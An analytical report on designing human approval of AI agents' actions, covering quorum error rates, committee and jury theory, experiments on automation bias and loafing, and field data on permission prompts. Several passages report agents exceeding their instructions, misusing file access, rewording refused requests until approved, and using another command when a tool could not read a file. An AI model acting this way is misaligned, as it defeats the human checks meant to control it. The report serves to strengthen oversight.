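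The first two people to answer may not be a random pair. If operations engineers answer faster and supply 80% of the approvals, the miss rate rises to 10.4%. A role quorum keeps it at 5% regardless of who answers first.

The worst rule in the table lets the requester ask an approver from the other function after a refusal. A bad action then fails only if both people refuse it, so more than half of bad actions get through. A company may have this rule without choosing it, if its software accepts one approval from anyone in the pool and lets the requester keep asking after a refusal.

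The shared blind spot raises the role quorum's miss rate from 5% to 12.6%. Actions in the blind spot, such as a transfer that breaches a contract neither the analyst nor the engineer has read, make up a tenth of all bad actions but nearly two-thirds of those that get through. Adding a second analyst lowers the miss rate to 8.6%. Adding a lawyer who has read the contract lowers it to 4.4%, assuming the lawyer misses 80% of the technical problems but only 10% of the contractual ones.

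### The price in refused work

Each additional approver might refuse a sound action. If two approvers each wrongly refuse 5% of sound actions, and their errors are independent, both approve 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of sound actions, and the company loses or delays the other 9.75%. Requiring a third such approver raises the share lost or delayed to 14.3%. The share is smaller if the approvers tend to refuse the same sound actions.

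Suppose again that 10 of the company's 1,000 requests are bad. Without the shared blind spot, a single approver releases three of the bad requests and refuses about 50 of the 990 sound ones. A role quorum releases an average of 0.5 bad requests and refuses about 97 sound ones.

Per thousand requests, the quorum therefore stops 2.5 more bad actions but also makes 47 more wrongful refusals, or about 19 for each extra bad action stopped. Leaving aside the approvers' time, this is worthwhile if a bad action does more than 19 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal. Losing the customer database would easily do that much damage, but sending a colleague the wrong version of a report probably wouldn't.

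Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, two economists' analysis of how organisations select projects, treated this trade-off in general. In their model, a committee of n members accepts a project if at least k of them approve. Raising k lets through fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. The best k depends on the members' error rates and on a ratio that Sah and Stiglitz call β:

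β = (share of bad projects × loss from a bad one) ÷ (share of good projects × gain from a good one)

The committee should require more approvals when β is higher. If 1% of an agent's requests are bad and approving a bad one does 99 times as much harm as approving a sound one does good, β is 1. With the error rates above, a role quorum is better than a single approver when β exceeds 0.19. A larger committee should also require more approvals, though the best k rises by less than one for each member added.

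Sah and Stiglitz also compared a committee, whose members all review every project, with a *hierarchy*, in which the second person sees only what the first has approved. If both people must approve and their error rates stay the same, both arrangements accept the same projects, but the hierarchy needs fewer reviews. For agents, the saving would be small, because the first approver would pass about 944 of the 1,000 requests to the second, who would be spared only about 56. Each request passed on would also have to wait for two reviews, one after the other.

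Their third arrangement, the *polyarchy*, accepts a project as soon as any one member approves it, like the rule that lets a requester try the other function. In the earlier *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) considered the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. That view is reasonable for economic projects, where a second chance can rescue a good idea that one person failed to appreciate, but it is a poor guide to deleting records, where the loss from one bad action can outweigh the gain from many sound ones.

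### Majorities and Condorcet's theorem

A company can reduce wrongful refusals by asking three people and requiring two to approve. If each person approves 20% of bad actions and refuses 5% of sound ones, and their errors are independent, the group approves 10.4% of bad actions and refuses 0.7% of sound ones. Both error rates are lower than a single approver's, although three people have to read each request. Requiring both of two approvers to agree lets through fewer bad actions, 4%, but refuses 9.75% of sound ones.

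The case for larger groups in majority voting rests on a theorem by the 18th-century French mathematician Condorcet. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, 2023) states it for an odd number of equally reliable voters who choose independently between two options. If each voter is right more often than not, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) call the independence premise "notoriously violated", and they prove that under more defensible premises large groups are better than small ones but still fallible. They relate their result to a 1993 theorem by Krishna Ladha about interchangeable voters, meaning that swapping any of them leaves the odds of every voting pattern unchanged. Ladha's theorem draws on Bruno de Finetti's result that, in a large group, interchangeable votes behave as if they were independent once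 some hidden feature of the case is fixed. For approvers, that feature could be the difficulty of the action.

However large the group, its majority will then be wrong about any case that more than half of its members would misjudge. Eckhardt and Lee found the same limit for programs that vote by majority. If 10% of bad actions are of a kind that each approver misses 90% of the time, a majority vote of a very large group will miss almost all of them. Requiring everyone's approval can catch some of these actions, but it also blocks many sound ones. A group of ten would still approve 35% of these bad actions and would refuse 40% of sound ones.

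Kaniovski (2008) proves that when votes are positively correlated, adding members can even lower a jury's chance of being right until the jury reaches a certain size, after which it helps. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a suitable voting rule still leads a very large group to the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. Adding more engineers who read the same summary would not make the covariance small. Adding people with different training and separate information might, but an approval pool is rarely large enough for a theorem about very large groups to offer much reassurance.

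Condorcet's theorem assumes that each voter is right more often than not, but an approver can meet that condition without catching any bad actions. If 10 of 1,000 requests are bad, someone who approves every request is right 990 times, yet a committee of such people would release all 10 bad actions. *Jury Theorems* explains that one of two answers is usually easier to recognise than the other, which makes voters' successes correlated even if they never communicate. A company therefore needs to know how often approvers are right about bad actions, separately from how often they are right overall.

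### When approvers know that someone else is checking

These calculations assume that an approver's miss rate is fixed, but people can put in less effort when they know a colleague will also check, as some experiments in other fields have found. If two approvers' errors are independent, the pair does no better than one careful person who misses 20% once each approver's miss rate rises to almost 45%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this happens at only 31%.

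A role quorum may encourage a narrower kind of neglect. The analyst may stop looking for operational hazards because an engineer will also review the request, and the engineer may stop looking for security flaws. If each misses everything outside their own field, the quorum misses 10% of bad actions instead of 5%, which is still much better than one approver but slightly worse than two random members who check everything. Telling each approver to review the whole request might prevent some of the neglect, but it would take more of their time.

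An approver who expects a second check may also apply a looser standard, approving doubtful requests they would have refused if deciding alone. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that an organisation's structure generally affects its members' decisions in this way. They leave the effect out of their main model, but show that fixed error rates can be consistent with some kinds of rational decision-making, even when each member takes the others into account.

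Sah and Stiglitz also assume that the members want the same thing and differ only in their judgement. Conflicts of interest violate this assumption. If the head of product presses both approvers to meet the launch date, both may approve an action they know is bad, and approvers who collude will do so every time.

Eckhardt and Lee assume that each input arrives at random, regardless of what came before, which is not true when an agent rewords a refused request. If new approvers judge each attempt independently, a role quorum that misses 5% of bad actions on the first attempt will let through 14.3% within three. Sending a reworded request back to the people who refused the original, with their reasons attached, would make it harder for the agent to succeed just by trying again.

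## Experiments on second checkers and mixed groups

The calculations so far assumed that one approver misses 20% of bad actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people using a conventional approval prompt approved 55% of the bad requests from AI agents. They worked alone, so the experiment doesn't show what a second approver adds. The evidence on that comes from experiments with older automation, visual inspection and software, mostly with students.

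### People approving requests from agents

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each judged 12 requests, of which six were sound and six broke a restriction set by the user. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send that report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request is bad only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

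Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, so 20 people tested each one.

| Interface | Bad requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact values the agent would pass to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact values, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
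| Same facts as the log, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated (the "ledger") | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The first two interfaces did not show the user's restriction. Someone who launched an agent may remember what they told it not to do, but a security analyst who sees only the request cannot know. A company that moves approval from the launcher to someone else therefore has to include the launcher's instructions in the request, or the new approver may do worse.

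These figures can also be used to roughly compare adding a person with adding information. If two people using the short description erred independently, they would both approve 30% of bad requests and 84% of sound ones, in about 33 seconds of combined time. One person with the full log does almost as well on bad requests and slightly better on sound ones, in 39 seconds. One person with the ledger does better than the pair on both kinds of request. The estimate for the pair is probably too favourable, because their errors would tend to overlap.

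It is less certain that the ledger is better than the log. After adjustment, the approval rate for bad requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, log users and ledger users each approved seven of 30 bad requests. This looks like the shared blind spot that the theory describes, but 30 decisions per group are too few to be sure.

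The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In real use, a monitoring program would have to work out the combined effect. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If approvers accepted every violation that the monitor missed, a single ledger user would approve about 32% of bad requests, no better than with the log. Adding approvers who read the same ledger would not help catch the 10.8% that the monitor missed.

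Real approvers may do worse than these volunteers, who faced as many bad requests as sound ones. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes a well-known finding from baggage and cancer screening that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Real approvers also see more requests. Wang and colleagues note that a single coding task can trigger dozens of approval prompts, and an engineer is unlikely to spend 39 seconds on each. On the other hand, an operations engineer knows the company's systems, while the volunteers judged invented tasks in an unfamiliar setting.

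*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment closer to supervision than to approval. Participants did eight online tasks themselves and watched recordings of an agent called Operator doing eight others, on sites that included manipulative designs. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. Hossain and colleagues, citing work by Tang and colleagues on this kind of oversight, report that it helped people avoid manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added mental effort. A supervisor who stops paying attention approves whatever happens next. In a system that holds the action until someone answers, the same lapse would only cause a delay, so results from one kind of system may not apply to the other.

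The agent's own explanation may also influence approvers. Hossain and colleagues deliberately kept it out of the ledger, so their experiment can't show whether it helps. They cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely too much on a system unless the explanations also made its answers easier to check. They also cite a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a new display helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but raised their confidence when they were wrong. In another 2026 study they cite, people rarely noticed when someone used a compromised agent to deceive them. But leaving the explanation out is also risky. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a questionnaire about reliance on machines, notes that people are more likely to stop checking a reliable aid if nothing explains its behaviour. An explanation that points to a particular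 line in the log seems safer than one that only argues for the action, though none of these studies tested that directly.

### Whether two people catch more of a machine's errors

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes two experiments with a simulated flight display. In the first, 80 students had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid could be wrong.

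The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students using it missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average. The aid still raised the overall score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89.

An approver is in a similar position to a student who receives a wrong instruction, because the agent proposes an action and the approver has to check it against other evidence. The unannounced events are more like a dangerous action that the sorting rules let through without asking anyone, which even a well-chosen approver can't catch.

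In the second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, making 48 crews of each size. The crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between pairs and individuals. If partners had erred independently and either could have stopped the other, the pairs would have followed only about 1.8 wrong instructions. A difference that large should have been detectable with this many crews. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in a journal article in 2000.

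In these pairs, however, only one student pressed the buttons. The other helped to monitor the display and also did multiplication problems. If the second student noticed nothing or stayed silent, the wrong response went ahead. Dual authorisation would at least have required the second student to respond. The result therefore applies better to an arrangement in which a colleague receives a copy of each request and may object.

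It is also unclear how far the result applies to professionals. Skitka mentions a parallel experiment in which two-person crews of pilots also showed automation bias, but no pilots worked alone for comparison. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports that a 2001 study of aircrews by Mosier, Skitka and others found no obvious benefit from teams. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that both experts and novices relax their checking. Experience with automation is therefore a weak reason to expect a second approver to stay alert.

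### Less effort or the same mistake

A pair may do no better than one person, either because each partner makes less effort than they would alone or because both do their best and miss the same things. Psychologists call the first problem *social loafing*. For example, people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too. They tend to loaf when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner seems competent, and when their own work duplicates someone else's. All three conditions can apply to a second approver.

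Skitka's experiment did not record how much each person checked, so it can't separate the two problems. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey did record this. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant, doing three tasks at once. In one task, an automated system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber 144 times, and participants could verify each diagnosis by opening two readings. Some participants were solely responsible for this task. Others believed that a partner at the next workstation was also responsible for it and that only the team's result would count.

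People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked 85. Pairs checked 125 between them, counting each diagnosis that at least one partner checked, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone.

The shortfall arose because each partner checked less than a person working alone. If both had worked as hard as a person alone and independently chosen which diagnoses to check, together they would have covered 137 diagnoses. At their reduced effort, they would have covered 119 by chance, slightly fewer than they did. They therefore missed the same diagnoses no more often than chance would predict. The automation made no errors during the experiment, though, so the figures measure how often people opened the readings, not whether they would have recognised a wrong diagnosis.

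Approval software could collect similar data by recording whether each approver opened the files, logs or tables attached to a request. If approvers in pairs open fewer attachments than approvers working alone, they are probably loafing. If they open everything and still approve the same bad requests, they need different knowledge or information.

### Making individual effort count

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments on whether expecting individual feedback reduces loafing among people who monitor automation with a partner. Participants with a partner who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their teams' combined results were no better than one person's. Those who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than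 one person did. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing.

A company can copy this remedy by telling approvers that it will show each of them how many planted bad requests they caught. The scores should also count sound requests they refused, since otherwise an approver could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Keeping each person's name in the log may not have the same effect if nobody looks at it.

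Results from professional pilots are less encouraging. In a flight simulation by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, holding pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly affect it. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. Holding the pilots accountable may have had little effect because they already felt responsible before the experiment. Students in a laboratory have less reason to feel responsible, and the same may be true of an engineer who approves requests as a side duty.

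Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming signals that had not been there. This weakens the case for asking approvers why they missed a planted request. An engineer may sincerely recall checking the network range when the log shows that they never opened it.

Individual feedback is probably more important in larger groups. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studied safety in nuclear organisations, which assumes that loafing reduces individual reliability by about 15% with each new person. Under that assumption, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. This illustrates why a company shouldn't keep adding approvers without checking how each one behaves.

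### Hiding the first answer from the second checker

In the experiments above, two people monitored the same process at the same time. Approvers more often act in turn, and the second may see that the first has approved. Cymek's 2024 study tested this sequential arrangement with a simulated medical scan. Participants searched noisy images for the letter E, which appeared in only one image in ten, and ignored similar Fs.

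In the first experiment, with 60 people, second inspectors could not see what the first had marked. A person working alone found 40% of the targets, while a pair found 71%, more than the roughly 64% expected if two people each worked independently at the solo rate. Pairs made twice as many false alarms, but still only three in 320 images. Knowing that someone else would also inspect the images did not reduce people's effort.

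This is much better than the pairs in the flight and chemical plant experiments did. One reason may be that participants had nothing else to do. Someone with two other tasks on the screen has a reason to leave the checking to a partner, and so does an engineer who receives approval requests while writing code.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that appeared to come from a highly reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant. In the last quarter of the experiment, the marks stopped, and second inspectors found an average of 3.1 of the nine targets, nearly the same as the 3.2 found by people working alone. Pairs again did much better than individuals, finding about 67% of the targets.

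Cymek summarises an earlier pair of experiments, by Cymek and Manzey (2022), in which seeing the first answer had a worse effect. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. They checked much less when they could see the ratings of a reliable first checker, but did not reduce their effort when they couldn't. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both conditions. In another study Cymek describes, people checked a document after someone else had. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first person had done the job well, but not if that person had been less reliable.

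These results favour hiding the first approver's answer until the second has decided, especially when approvers are busy with other work. This has few drawbacks, although it rules out the time saved by having the second person see only what the first has approved. The approvers can still discuss the request after both have recorded an answer. However, looking for letters in noise requires no knowledge of contracts or databases, so the experiments provide little evidence on the other reason for showing approvers each other's work, which is that one may notice something the other lacks the training to see.

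### A machine as the first checker

Software may check an agent's request first, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's advice on high-stakes actions. The human approver is then a second checker, paired with software that appears reliable.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, tested a similar arrangement with 42 students who searched images of circuit boards for defects. One group received boards that a robot had apparently already inspected, with its findings marked. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the experiment and missed five in the last quarter. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2.

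Both groups spent about the same time on each board and examined about the same area. The students with the robot seem to have looked at the defects without taking them in. Tracking how long approvers take, as IMDA suggests companies do, would not have detected this inattention. Even a record of which files each approver opened could miss it. Planted requests would be more likely to detect it, because they test whether the approver caught the problem.

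Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch interpret the result as possible social loafing, but it could equally be automation bias. The students working alone never saw any marks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having a partner from the effect of seeing 72 correct marks in a row. Either explanation has much the same practical consequence for an approver who reviews requests after a reliable screening program. A company could have approvers judge some requests before seeing the program's output, and compare those answers with the ones they give after seeing it.

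### Independent work that fails together

People can also make the same mistakes without seeing each other's work or relying on a partner. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, using 27 versions of a program that people at two universities had written separately from the same specification. According to Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each version.

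The versions failed together so often that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a later analysis, describes the individual versions as extremely reliable, so careless programming is a poor explanation for the joint failures.

Supporters of multiversion programming attacked the study. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they accused some critics of misstating what the pair had done. Their original conclusion applied only to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment". One experiment can't establish how much errors overlap in general, but it can show that separate work doesn't guarantee independent errors. The recent test of programs written by coding agents also suggests this.

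Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that versions of a program fail independently when the program must almost never fail. They also argued that the subjective arguments for this assumption were too weak to replace an experiment. Shared failures are much easier to measure among approvers, who fail often enough that a company can plant bad requests and count how often different approvers miss the same ones.

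The chemical plant experiment found no excess overlap, while the programming experiment found a lot, probably because the tasks differed. The reaction chambers were much alike, so partners had no particular reason to skip the same ones. In programming, some inputs are harder for nearly everyone. Agents' requests are probably more like the programming problem. A transfer to an unknown bank account is easy to question, but the invoice report with the wrong rows would fool many people. Hiding approvers' answers from each other prevents copying, but it doesn't make that report easier to judge.

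### Instructions, training and expertise

The case for a mixed pool is that people from different functions find different requests difficult. Some of that difference may come from what they look for as well as what they know. An engineer who has never thought to check where an agent's instructions came from might catch some security flaws if told to check.

Skitka's second experiment compared ways of instructing people. Students told only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed, on average, 3.8 of the six wrong ones. Students told they must verify every instruction followed 3.3, and adding the word "Verify" to each message made no significant difference. Students who also learned about the two kinds of automation error and how to avoid them followed 2.6, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. The training did not help them notice events the aid had failed to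 announce.

Explaining automation bias cut the errors by about a third, at least during a single session. This gives some support to the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. The trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, so the training can't replace a better approver or a clearer request. The order to verify everything worked less well, which suggests that a checkbox labelled "I have checked this action" will do little by itself.

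Code review, in which a developer reads another's changes before they go into a program, is closer to approving an agent's action than watching gauges is. *Less is More* (2022) describes an online experiment on whether developers find more security flaws when explicitly asked to focus on security. Some developers also received a security checklist. The request was expected to help by changing the reviewer's attitude, and the checklist by guiding the search. However, a checklist with items unrelated to the change might make the review worse.

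The same distinction can help a company decide whether to add a security analyst to its pool. If engineers catch most planted security flaws once the company asks them to look, the analyst would be catching flaws that engineers could catch with better instructions. If they still miss the flaws, they probably lack the analyst's knowledge. Once prompted to check for unnecessary personal data, the budgeting company's engineer could easily notice that the records include birth dates. Recognising that the supplier's network range is dangerously wide takes more training.

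None of these experiments compares people from different functions on the same requests, so none tests the main advantage claimed for a mixed pool. In a simple test, security analysts, operations engineers and software engineers would all judge the same requests alone. Researchers would then pair their answers, both within and across functions, to measure how far their mistakes overlap. Because everyone worked alone, loafing could not affect the result. In a second round, approvers would know that they had a partner, and any drop in individual performance would show how much of the benefit they lose in practice.

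The main obstacle is the number of requests needed. In the earlier example, two security analysts jointly missed 13% of bad actions and a mixed pair missed 5%. Researchers would need roughly 200 bad requests to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, and more if the answers depended heavily on a few individuals. If one request in ten were bad, each approver would have to judge 2,000 requests, which would take about 21 hours at the pace of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers who used the full log.

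## Field observation of approvals at work

In the experiments, people had to answer every request they saw. At work they can turn the requests off or approve them without reading, and records of ordinary work show how often they do either. These records seldom show what a different approver would have done, because nobody assigns approvers to requests at random.

### When nobody reads the request

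*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated attack, and 83 describe a flaw that nobody had shown to cause damage. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the action would do, with six reports involving both.

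A better-qualified approver would not have helped where the agent acted without asking. In the other cases, a person could have read the prompt and still not known what they were approving. One prompt showed the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. A security analyst might think to open the script, but an analyst who relied on the prompt alone would know no more than the engineer about what the script does.

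The software around the agent contributed to the problem in 218 of the reports, often by failing to recognise a dangerous action. For example, some agents could not read a file with one tool, so they used an ordinary system command to read it instead.

People post about disasters and rarely about uneventful approvals, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often approval fails. Zhong and colleagues also excluded reports in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. That makes sense in a study of misbehaving agents, but it removes the cases in which the person who launched the agent is the least suitable approver. We therefore can't tell from these reports how often a second person would have stopped an action the launcher wanted.

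Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. They propose a filesystem that holds an agent's changes for users to review together, and prompts them in advance only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret. On 112 routine tasks, users had to make fewer decisions, and the agents' success rate did not fall. At the budgeting company, an engineer could use this filesystem to review a day's file edits in one sitting, but it would not help with the transfer of customer records to the supplier.

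### How often people accept a prompt

The person who launches Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is usually the one who answers its approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

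Most commands are harmless, so even a careful approver would accept most of them, and a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which shows that they are willing to say no. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and a single command leaves less room for such preferences.

The evidence that people avoid the prompts altogether is clearer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt.

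Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused 45% of bad requests even with the least informative prompt, but they had no other task and half of their requests were bad. The testers were busy coding and saw one bad command among many sound ones, which is much closer to an approver's ordinary work.

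The testers, though, were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if something went wrong. An operations engineer who would have to restore the payment service at night has a stronger reason to read the prompt. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automated check called auto mode that replaces most of the prompts. The check blocked 89% of the same commands.

If real approvers were as inattentive as the testers, adding more of them would help little. Two such people making independent errors would catch 25% of dangerous commands, and matching the automated check would take 16 people. A company would do better to have one person read a few requests carefully.

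The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands the check missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too. A company that has a person review what an automated check lets through should expect that person to catch a smaller share of the dangerous commands than they would catch of dangerous commands in general.

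Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible explanation. But unless the switch was timed at random, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic also reports a comparison from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval on may have done so because their work was riskier, so the difference could exist even if both kinds of review were equally good.

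Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, the automated check missed 17%. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, it might treat an instruction to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The person who launched the agent is well placed to correct this mistake because they know what they meant.

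### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

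Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. Some may well have, but users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions, and another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Experience also may not have caused the difference, since people who dislike supervising an agent closely may be more likely to keep using one for 750 sessions.

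Interrupting is a poor substitute for approval when an action takes effect at once. An engineer watching the budgeting company's agent could stop a long copy halfway, but the supplier would already have half the records. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's other customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An organisation could therefore let experienced users supervise most actions as they prefer and still require approval for the few irreversible ones.

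A company's heaviest users of agents are natural choices for approvers because they know how agents fail, but they are also the most likely to have stopped reading individual requests in their own work. Their knowledge could still make them good approvers of a colleague's requests. The company should test this with planted requests before relying on it.

Supervision also appears to decrease as tasks get more complex. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks.

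### Twice the work for each reviewer

More agents will make more requests, and there may not be enough people who can judge them. Software companies have already met this problem in code review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI, measured by the number of *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program) that each engineer merged. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 a month by April 2026.

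The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The total number of pull requests that received a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. Reviewers with twice as many changes to approve probably read some of them less carefully, although an approval without comment may still follow a careful reading.

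He and colleagues have good evidence that AI raised developers' output. Their main estimate is a 46% increase, based on comparing each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same month. Their evidence that the extra output caused the decline in human review is weaker, because it comes from only one company's trend. The company also began approving some changes automatically, so some of the decline was a deliberate choice.

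Code quality did not visibly suffer either. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The measures are even less reassuring for actions that nobody can undo.

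*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI, but only the code they publish. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. If so, a company might gain more by dealing with those people's unreviewed changes than by imposing a new rule on everyone.

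*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who had adopted automated review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews. They may have adopted it because they were already overloaded, so this does not show that the tools fail to help.

A software company can ask more developers to review each other's code, but it can't find another security analyst as easily. Suppose the budgeting company's analyst reads 200 agent requests a day and spends 39 seconds on each, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the full log. That takes a little over two hours a day. If the number of requests doubles, it takes more than four hours, and a role quorum with three functions needs 13 hours of people's time. The company would have to cut the number of requests, hire more approvers or accept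 less careful reading. If it doesn't choose, overworked approvers will probably read less carefully.

### Boards, managers and peers

Many companies send important changes to a *change advisory board*, a group outside the team that wrote the change. DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys people who build and run software, compared this kind of approval with *peer review* by colleagues. *Streamlining change approval*, DORA's summary of findings from its 2019 report, says that approval by an outside board or a senior manager was associated with worse software delivery performance. DORA found no evidence that a more formal external process was associated with a lower *change fail rate*, the share of changes that cause a failure.

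According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA suggests this is because slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. It recommends peer review during development, with automated tests to catch bad changes early. Peer review still meets the requirement for separation of duties because someone other than the author checks each change.

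Survey answers can't show that the boards caused the poor results. A company may set up a board because its changes keep failing, and DORA says that organisations often respond to stability problems by adding approvals. Banks and other companies with old, fragile systems may have both more boards and slower releases. The performance measure also includes speed, so any step that delays changes will lower a company's score, even if it prevents some disasters. When the same person describes both the approval process and the results, frustration with the process may bias both answers.

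*Implementing technology change*, by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), draws on companies' records as well as questionnaires and covers more than a million changes that financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Major changes caused an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for changes overall.

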